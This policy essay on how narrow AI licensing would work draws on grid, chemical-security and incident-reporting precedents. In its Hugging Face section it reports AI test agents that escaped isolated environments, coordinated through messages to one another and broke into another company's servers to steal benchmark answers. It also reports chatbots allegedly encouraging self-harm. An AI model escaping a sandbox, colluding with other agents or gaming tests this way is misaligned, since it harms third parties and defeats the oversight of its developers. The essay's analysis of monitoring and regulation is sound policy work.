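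Political pressure on the staff who run voluntary tests is a concern, and it would matter more if the same staff could keep a product off the market. A utility that was refused a licence and a town whose waterworks was granted one would both want to know that engineers had made the decision. Congress could require the agency to publish a short reason for every refusal and waiver, and could let applicants appeal to someone outside the agency.

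## How coverage grows, shrinks and lapses

A narrow licence may broaden over time. Suppose Congress required approval for any AI that changes chlorine doses at waterworks serving more than 100,000 people. Ten years later, the regulator might have lowered the threshold to 10,000 people, which would bring more waterworks under the licence. It might have kept the threshold but started to require monthly tests, which would put more duties on the same waterworks. Or it might have begun refusing licences because officials disliked a model's answers about politics, which would give the government more reasons to use its power even though the coverage and tests stayed the same.

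People who warn about scope creep often mean all of these changes. The term is more useful if it means growth beyond a rule's original purpose without a new decision by the legislature. Lowering the threshold to 10,000 might not qualify. If Congress wanted to prevent mass poisoning, and a town of 20,000 turned out to be as exposed as a city, the lower threshold would serve Congress's original purpose. Refusing a licence for political reasons would clearly be scope creep, even if the number of licensed systems never changed.

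### Four expansions of the grid standards

The standards still exclude local distribution, which Congress left out of the grid law in 2005, but they have otherwise grown a good deal. Two of the four main expansions followed the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network-management program.

| Change | Who started it | What prompted it | What grew |
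|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for low-rated systems, from 2013 | FERC, then NERC's board | Vague requirements, then SolarWinds | Duties |
| Supply-chain rules, from 2016 | FERC | Malware that spread through vendors' software | Duties |
| Monitoring inside protected networks, from 2022 | FERC | SolarWinds | Duties |
| Registration of smaller solar, wind and battery sites, from 2022 | FERC | Solar farms that stopped supplying power when they should have kept running | Number of companies |

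In 2013 FERC approved the rule requiring only written security policies for low-rated systems, but it told NERC to make the rule more specific. By 2016 FERC had approved a version that required controls such as locks and limits on network connections. Later revisions dealt with infected laptops and memory sticks, and NERC's board then started another round of revisions. Since April 2026 companies have needed the ability to detect and cut off vendors' remote access to these systems. The 2026 rule on authenticating remote users came out of a review that NERC began after the SolarWinds hack. A small power plant may therefore have many more duties than it had in 2013, even if its capacity hasn't grown.

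The supply-chain rules also added duties for companies that were already covered, without extending coverage to others, including vendors. FERC ordered the rules in 2016. One commissioner, Cheryl LaFleur, dissented because she wanted the industry to have another chance to comment first. When FERC approved NERC's draft in 2018, it told NERC to extend the rules to the systems that control access to protected networks.

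The monitoring standard, CIP-015, shows how an undefined term leaves room for coverage to grow. In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to require monitoring inside the "CIP-networked environment", so that companies could spot intruders who had got past their defences. FERC didn't define the phrase. NERC's draft covered only networks inside the electronic security perimeter, on the grounds that the industry's resources were limited and should go where they mattered most.

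FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved the draft but found it too narrow, because an attacker could take over the systems outside the perimeter that control logins and doors, then enter the protected network as a trusted user. FERC gave NERC until September 2026 to extend the monitoring to those systems. FERC said it had always meant to include them, but NERC's narrower reading was partly understandable, since the 2023 order had given the perimeter as an example of a zone to monitor. FERC also said that the disputed phrase doesn't cover a company's whole network, which should reduce future disagreement about its scope.

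The last expansion brought in new companies. Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters, which can react badly to a brief disturbance. During California's Blue Cut fire in August 2016, faults on transmission lines caused inverters to cut about 1,200 megawatts of solar output, although the fire had not damaged the solar farms. Similar events followed in California and Texas. In November 2022 FERC told NERC to register the owners of smaller sites that together affect the grid's reliability. NERC set the threshold at 20 MVA for sites connected at 60 kilovolts or more and had until May 2026 to finish registering them.

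A 40-MVA solar farm on a 69-kilovolt transmission line now belongs on NERC's register, which it didn't before. Rooftop panels and solar farms on local distribution lines are still excluded. NERC changed its register without changing the definition of the bulk electric system, so the cybersecurity standards, which depend on that definition, don't automatically apply to the newly registered facilities.

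This looks more like closing a gap than scope creep. Congress had given FERC authority over the whole bulk-power system, and regulators had chosen the 100-kilovolt threshold themselves. An AI law with a broad statutory limit and a narrow initial threshold would give its regulator similar room to expand coverage. Consumer products would be protected from later expansion only if the statute itself excluded them.

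### The lapse of the chemical rules

Coverage under the chemical rules barely grew. DHS could add or remove a chemical only through formal rulemaking, and it never completed a major revision of the 2007 list. In January 2021 CISA asked for comments on removing 49 explosives that another federal agency already regulated, but they were still on the list when CFATS expired two and a half years later. The exemptions for waterworks, ports and other sites also lasted until then.

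CFATS was vulnerable because its authority had an expiry date. Congress first authorised the programme in 2006 for three years, then renewed it mostly through short extensions in spending bills. A 2014 law added four years, and further extensions lasted until July 2023. The House then voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. When supporters tried to take up the bill in the Senate on 26 July, Rand Paul objected, and the Senate soon left for its summer recess. According to the Congressional Research Service, Paul argued that the rules burdened companies, kept new firms out of the industry and largely duplicated other agencies' work. The authority expired on 28 July.

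CISA told roughly 3,300 high-risk sites that the rules no longer bound them, in a notice reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). Other sites no longer had to report their chemicals. The blog predicted that reviving the programme would get harder with time, because members of Congress would each want to add their favourite changes.

Three years later, GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, described what CISA had lost. CISA can't inspect sites or order them to fix anything, and it has no way to learn which sites have become high-risk. It no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. If Congress revived CFATS, CISA would probably have to use new filings to replace much of its information about the industry.

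Companies and officials most often mentioned the loss of the check for terrorist ties. Only the government can compare employees' names with its watchlist, and CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people when the authority ended. The service cost CISA about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary checks, asking Congress for authority if necessary. CISA rejected the recommendation, although its officials agreed that the gap was a significant risk.

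That risk is hard to estimate. A CISA official named Murray estimated in Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress* that the checks missed in the first four months of the lapse "likely would have identified" a suspected terrorist. The programme had flagged more than ten people since 2015. If the total was close to ten, it flagged about one person every nine months, and the chance of flagging at least one in four months was only about a third. CISA checked fewer people in the early years, so the later rate may have been higher. At the average rate, the checks missed by December 2026 would have flagged about four people. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the lapse's overall effect on security.

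CISA's chemical-sector staff fell from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in fiscal 2025. The drop didn't immediately follow the lapse, as 96 percent of the posts were still filled in the first fiscal year after it. GAO attributes the loss of services to the personnel cuts of 2025. However, Chemical Facility Security News (2026) quotes a budget summary that lists the end of CFATS as one reason for cutting 178 posts and $40 million. The summary also proposed ending ChemLock, the voluntary programme that CISA had recommended to sites in place of the rules.

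CISA's total staff fell by a third, from roughly 3,300 employees to about 2,200, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026). Its chemical-sector staff fell by three quarters. Once the law no longer required their work, chemical specialists were probably easier to cut than their colleagues.

Congress has not restored the programme. The chair of the House Homeland Security Committee requested GAO's report, so some interest remains, but there is little sign that either chamber is advancing a bill to revive it.

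### A reporting law that let the agency set its scope

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires much less of companies than a licence would. Covered companies would have to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Congress limited coverage to critical infrastructure sectors but left CISA's director to define which entities in them are covered in the final rule, according to the statutory text quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

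CISA estimated that its proposed rule of April 2024 would cover 316,244 entities, almost 100 times as many as CFATS covered in its last months. In the 16 official sectors, the rule would have covered nearly every organisation too large to count as a small business, as well as smaller ones that met sector-specific tests. The food and agriculture sector includes restaurants, so a large restaurant chain would have had to report a serious cyberattack.

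Congress told the agency to decide who must report, so the broad coverage isn't scope creep. A broad duty to report may also be sensible, since news of an attack on one company can warn others. But this breadth is a strong argument against copying the phrase "critical infrastructure sector" into a licensing law, because a hamburger chain might then need permission to use an AI system that takes orders.

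Many commenters wanted a narrower rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), the National Cyber Director said officials had given much attention to fitting the rule to existing requirements. CISA sent the final version to the White House at the start of October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 10 November and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The final count could be well below 316,244.

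New legislation can also widen what counts as critical infrastructure. Two bills introduced in September 2026 concern biotechnology, which has no critical infrastructure designation. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) describes an effort to protect the industry as if it had one, while *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (Bergeson, 2026) describes an outright designation. If an AI licence covered everything that other laws designate as critical infrastructure, biotechnology companies could come under it without Congress having voted on their use of AI.

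### Europe's list and China's filing duty

Article 7 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more limited power to change coverage. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without a new law, but only if the use falls within one of the eight areas already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses already there. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. The Commission could probably add AI that recommends how much power a plant should produce, because infrastructure is one of the areas, but it could not add companion chatbots as such, because none of the areas covers them.

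Removing a use is harder than adding one. The Commission has to find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection, so the list is more likely to grow than shrink within its eight areas.

So far, companies have faced less coverage in practice than the Act provided for. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on the list by February 2026 but produced only a draft, in May. The July amendments then postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and gave AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Parliament and the governments made that decision openly, in a new law, but the delay will have lasting effects because many systems already in use are exempt.

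In China, a duty to file with the authorities became a requirement to get their approval, though it applied to the same services. A 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms gave companies ten working days after launching a service to file, and the 2023 rules on generative AI referred back to that procedure. Loesel describes how officials began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". They could do this simply by declining to issue a filing number.

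Loesel, who opposes government review before release, concludes that any such review will "inevitably" become a tool of political power. He imagines an American agency that first checks whether a model helps with cyberattacks and later asks why it disagrees with federal policy. The use of export law against two chatbots in June 2026 makes that fear easier to understand. But "inevitably" is too strong, because DHS collected forms from chemical sites for 16 years without turning the form into a permit.

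One reason may be that a chemical site didn't need an answer from DHS to keep operating. An AI law that required a short filing for many systems and a licence for a few could do the same by making the filing valid as soon as the company submits it. The regulator could still ask questions or require a full application, but it couldn't block a harmless tool by failing to process its filing.

### What each restraint prevented and what it cost

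The limit on FERC's jurisdiction has held up best. It lasted through all four expansions, even though FERC started most of them, and companies could have gone to court if FERC had ignored it. Its drawback grows as equipment changes. Few homes had batteries or smart thermostats in 2005, and FERC can't extend the standards to these devices now without a new law.

Named exclusions have been almost as durable. DHS never brought waterworks under CFATS, so their chlorine stayed outside the rules. An AI law that exempted "consumer products" by name would protect chatbots and photo editors, but it might also exempt a company that can turn half a million air conditioners on or off at once. The exemption should therefore cover customers' use of the product but not the company's central control of all the units.

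How long a numerical threshold lasts depends on who can change it. NERC lowered the registration threshold for solar farms from 75 to 20 MVA without a vote in Congress. The chemical thresholds stayed the same because changing them required a formal rulemaking, and some may have become outdated. Congress could let a regulator lower an AI threshold only within a fixed range, say from 100,000 people to 50,000. This would prevent coverage from gradually expanding to systems that serve towns of 20,000, but the regulator couldn't protect those towns quickly if a new danger appeared.

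Companies subject to the grid standards also vote on them. A draft normally needs a two-thirds majority, weighted by type of company, before NERC's board can adopt it. The votes let engineers remove unworkable requirements, but they have delayed the growth of coverage more than prevented it, because FERC can direct NERC to widen a standard. In 2024, after the industry voted down drafts on how solar and wind plants should respond to disturbances, NERC's board used a special procedure to get a standard through.

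The delay can be long. Companies running certain control centres have to comply with the monitoring standard first, in October 2028, almost eight years after the discovery of SolarWinds. Other companies have another 24 months, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. A frontier AI model would have had many successors by then. A vote by AI developers would have a further problem, because there are only a few of them and each could gain from rules that keep out new competitors.

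Within months, court review stopped EPA's attempt to add cybersecurity to water inspections. Court review may have become a stronger check since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. But neither the water case nor the customer's lawsuit over Anthropic's models produced a ruling that would bind the next official who tries something similar. Courts also do little about coverage that is too narrow, since the people an exemption endangers may not know about it or have the money to sue.

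A sunset clause is the only one of these restraints that forces Congress to reconsider the law, but the law also ends if Congress neglects to renew it. The House voted to keep CFATS by a margin of 408 votes, yet the programme ended because the Senate didn't vote in time.

The 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks has had similar trouble since its ten-year term ended in September 2025. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul, now chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. According to Geller's *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026), associations of infrastructure operators asked in November for another ten years. A deadline gives opponents a chance to fix a law's faults, but it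 also lets a single influential senator bargain over its renewal.

An expiry date that the agency can extend by itself is less risky. An executive order of April 2025 required FERC to put such dates in its rules under three energy laws. FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled "Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting"* (2025) added them to only 53 regulations. It generally left out regulations that FERC needed for its legal duties, including reliability, and it listed no cybersecurity standards. Most of the 53 were outdated, such as one that had mattered only between 2003 and 2005 and others that required paper copies.

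FERC removed the expiry date from one item, voluntary guidance on smart-grid standards, in response to a single objection. The remaining rules were due to lapse on 5 December 2026. FERC sent another rule to the White House in November, and Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026) says this rule will probably extend some of them. The order allows extensions of up to five years at a time.

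FERC chose rules that hardly anyone used, so the exercise is little evidence of how a conditional date would work for a serious safety rule. Such a date would probably be a weak check on an agency that wanted to keep its powers, since the agency could just extend the rule. But an agency that had lost interest in licensing AI could end the scheme by doing nothing.

Legislators would also have to decide what happens to licences on the expiry date. When CFATS lapsed, chemical sites had fewer duties. But if a ban on unlicensed AI outlasted the regulator's power to grant licences, no waterworks could lawfully connect a new tool. A safer design would make the core of the law permanent and put the expiry date on additions. For example, the regulator could extend the licensing requirement to wastewater plants for three years, and the extension would then end unless Congress confirmed it. Congress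 would sometimes let a useful addition lapse through inattention, but the waterworks in the original law would stay covered.

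## Harms a narrow licence would not reach

Even if Congress drew the boundary perfectly, a licence for infrastructure and weapons would not address several harms that people blamed on AI in 2026. States sued over what a chatbot told teenagers, hackers robbed a cryptocurrency exchange with some help from the exchange's own AI tool, and AI agents inside OpenAI broke into another company. These cases support requiring approval for more uses only if approval could have prevented them, which is doubtful for the robbery.

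### Chatbots and children

On 14 October 2026 seven states separately sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws. Florida had sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) calls that suit the first such case by a state. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents.

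These are allegations. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards on subjects such as suicide, and all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate that version. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

An infrastructure licence would not cover a chatbot on a teenager's phone. A weapons licence might cover it, because OpenAI already treats some of its products as chemical and biological risks. But its reviewers would check only whether the model could help someone make a weapon, as under the 2024 Senate bill. Parents might then wrongly assume that the government had checked that the product was safe for children.

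A wider licence could include child-safety tests, but they would be hard to design. In *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, Love (2026) reports that parents in North Carolina say their 13-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with Google's AI. A test of single questions could miss harm that builds over months. The regulator would need long simulated conversations before release and evidence from real users afterwards.

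### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's own report on the attack, which the hackers spent five months preparing. The hackers got malicious software onto one engineer's computer in June and onto another's in September, the second time by posing as an employer. On 20 October they used the second computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to drain wallets connected to the internet.

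By 3 November about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent, had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied it.

A licence limited to power, water, chemicals and weapons would not have covered an AI tool at an exchange. Adding finance to the list, for example by requiring approval for any AI that can move customers' money, might not have covered it either. The public account describes the tool as a way to reach developers' computers, and the hackers made the transfers with stolen credentials.

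In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the novelty of the hack was its use of the victim's own AI. He said none of the other steps required a model, and he listed an overly broad permission to deploy software among the weaknesses. Stricter limits on who could change the wallet systems would have addressed that weakness more directly than an AI licence.

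The theft also exposes a gap in sectors that a narrow licence would cover. An assistant on a water company's office network might need no licence because it has no permission to change chlorine doses, but it could still help an intruder reach the computer of an engineer who has that permission. Company-wide security rules would have to address this risk, as the grid standards partly do.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

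In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never meant to release. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out, left messages for one another and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the exercises. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

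The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed OpenAI's scoring software would also check how they had found it. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the others.

An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance, and the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

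Observers disagree about how independently the agents acted. Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher who used to work at the evaluator METR, says the AI decided by itself to steal the answers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* replies that people had trained the models to find security weaknesses, set them a hacking test and removed some of their safeguards. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. OpenAI created the conditions, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

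An infrastructure licence would not have applied to OpenAI's model, because it wasn't connected to a power or water plant. A weapons licence might have covered it because of its hacking ability, but only if the law required approval for use inside the company. A licence required before release would not have applied, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model.

Approving the public product would not have been enough. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, within days of the administration clearing GPT-5.6 for wide release. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A regulator who had tested only the public version would have learned little about how the same model behaved in the laboratory without those instructions and software.

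Legislators could require approval before training or internal use, as *Certified Safe* and the draft SAFE AI Act propose in different ways. But a developer often learns how well a model can hack by running this kind of test, so the regulator would have to approve the test environment before anyone knew how dangerous the model was. OpenAI had tested its isolated computers, and an inspector might well have approved them, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws.

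Continuous monitoring looks more useful here than a one-time approval. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had not applied that kind of monitoring to these tests.

### The case for wider approval

The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 included 20 organisations, from Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Its members argued that the government should set binding standards because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. They also wanted models to be examined more before companies deploy them, even for internal use.

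The letter did not explicitly ask for a licence. Congress could adopt binding standards and compulsory audits and still let companies release models without permission. But if a company had to prove before release that it met the standards, that would be close to requiring approval.

OpenAI's account of the July incident is the coalition's best evidence. The company is wealthy and employs some of the world's leading specialists, yet it saw a warning sign in May and did not recognise its importance for weeks. In August, 15 states demanded more openness about the incident, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In a letter to the company, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised it for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated. OpenAI says it had tested the environment,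 but the testing was plainly inadequate.

Supporters could also argue that a government team already testing a model for weapons risks could check for other dangers with little extra work. That may be true of a developer's controls over its own agents, which the same engineers could examine, but testing whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely 13-year-old takes different expertise.

The three cases support wider approval most strongly for powerful models inside AI companies. A parent can refuse to install a chatbot, and an exchange's customers can move their money, but Hugging Face had no dealings with the research model and could not have known that OpenAI was testing it.

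### The case for a narrow licence or none

Opponents of broad licensing, such as the Center for Data Innovation, argue that it would slow useful products without making them safer. In Beijing, reviews take two months on average. If the two models that Anthropic released three weeks apart in September 2026 had each needed a review of that length, the second would have been waiting for approval before the first reached the public.

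Restrictions can also hurt people who defend computer systems. After the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the models most useful for investigating such an attack have safeguards that stop them from analysing attack data. One response to the incident in Fortune (2026) calls for "broad access to AI for every defender". Companies chose those safeguards themselves, so the episode is only indirect evidence against licensing. But a regulator that expected strict safeguards in every approved model would probably make the problem more common.

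Licensing also favours large companies, because much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If preparing an application cost $3 million, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 30 percent. Large companies may therefore have a reason to support rules they can afford. In August, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children in an $18 billion settlement, then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. Fortune reports that OpenAI has made a similar appeal. Both companies may sincerely want to protect children, but they would also benefit if their rivals had the same costs.

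Loesel's main objection is political, and his strongest evidence is what happened to China's filing duty. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic is an American example. Widening the list of harms would make the political problem worse. Engineers can usually agree on whether a chlorine dose is too high, but Americans disagree deeply about what a chatbot should tell a 15-year-old about sex, religion or an election. A regulator with power over those answers would be an obvious target for each new administration.

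Ball's draft statute would rely more on the courts, whose record so far is mixed. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed federal dockets and the websites of state attorneys general and found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

The best-known case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a decision on whether the app had caused the death.

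Character.AI filed for bankruptcy after investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. The bankruptcy suggests that litigation can put great pressure on a company without producing a ruling that others must follow, and later victims may find little money left.

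State governments can sue more effectively than a single family, as the Meta settlement showed. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes how other states could adapt Kentucky's complaint to their own laws. Federal regulators can also act. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, and the FDA already reviews AI in medical devices. For harm to consumers, a new licence would be an alternative to laws that have started to work, though slowly and only after people have been hurt.

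### Reporting, liability and emergency powers

Congress could keep the licence narrow and add lighter rules for everything else. The three main options would have had very different effects on the 2026 cases.

| Added to a narrow licence | Chatbot that harms a child | Theft like Binance's | Model out of control inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| General incident reporting | Could reveal a pattern that one family can't see | Could warn other exchanges | Could alert officials early, if near misses count |
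| Liability | Could compensate the family and force a redesign | Could make an exchange repay its customers | Could compensate a victim such as Hugging Face |
| Emergency power to halt a model | Could stop the harm, but might cut off every user | Would have done little, because the AI tool played a small part | Could stop the model, if officials knew in time |

How much a reporting rule achieves depends on what companies have to report. If OpenAI had been required to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the limit in the federal cyber reporting law, its report would have been due on 22 July, counting from the alarm on 19 July. OpenAI told the public a day before that anyway. If the rule had also covered near misses, such as an agent gaining internet access that its developer had forbidden, the 72 hours could have begun in late May. Officials would then have had a report about six weeks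 before the break-in.

A rule that required reports of all misbehaviour would produce too many to read, because agents often take simple shortcuts such as looking up an answer on a public website. Congress could require reports only when a model gets past its developer's security controls or enters someone else's systems. Reports about chatbots would need different rules, partly to keep teenagers' conversations private.

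Liability covers the widest range of harms and doesn't require legislators to predict them. It is a reasonable complement to a narrow licence for chatbots and exchanges, but a weak one for a disaster whose costs exceed the developer's assets.

Emergency powers are meant for such disasters. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

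An order would probably have come too late in the July incident, because OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alarm. The company now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. After Amazon's warning, the government took most of a day to send its letter about Fable. Requiring a working switch may therefore matter more than the power to order its use, which would be most valuable against a company that refused to act. Neither would stop copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

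An emergency power also needs limits that the Fable order lacked, such as published criteria, an expiry date and a quick appeal. Near-miss reporting seems the best first addition to a narrow licence, since officials can't use an emergency power on an internal model they have never heard of. The Lieu and Moran bill would leave CISA to decide which companies, models and incidents it covers. Congress left similar decisions to CISA in the cyber reporting law, and the final rule for that law is more than a year late.
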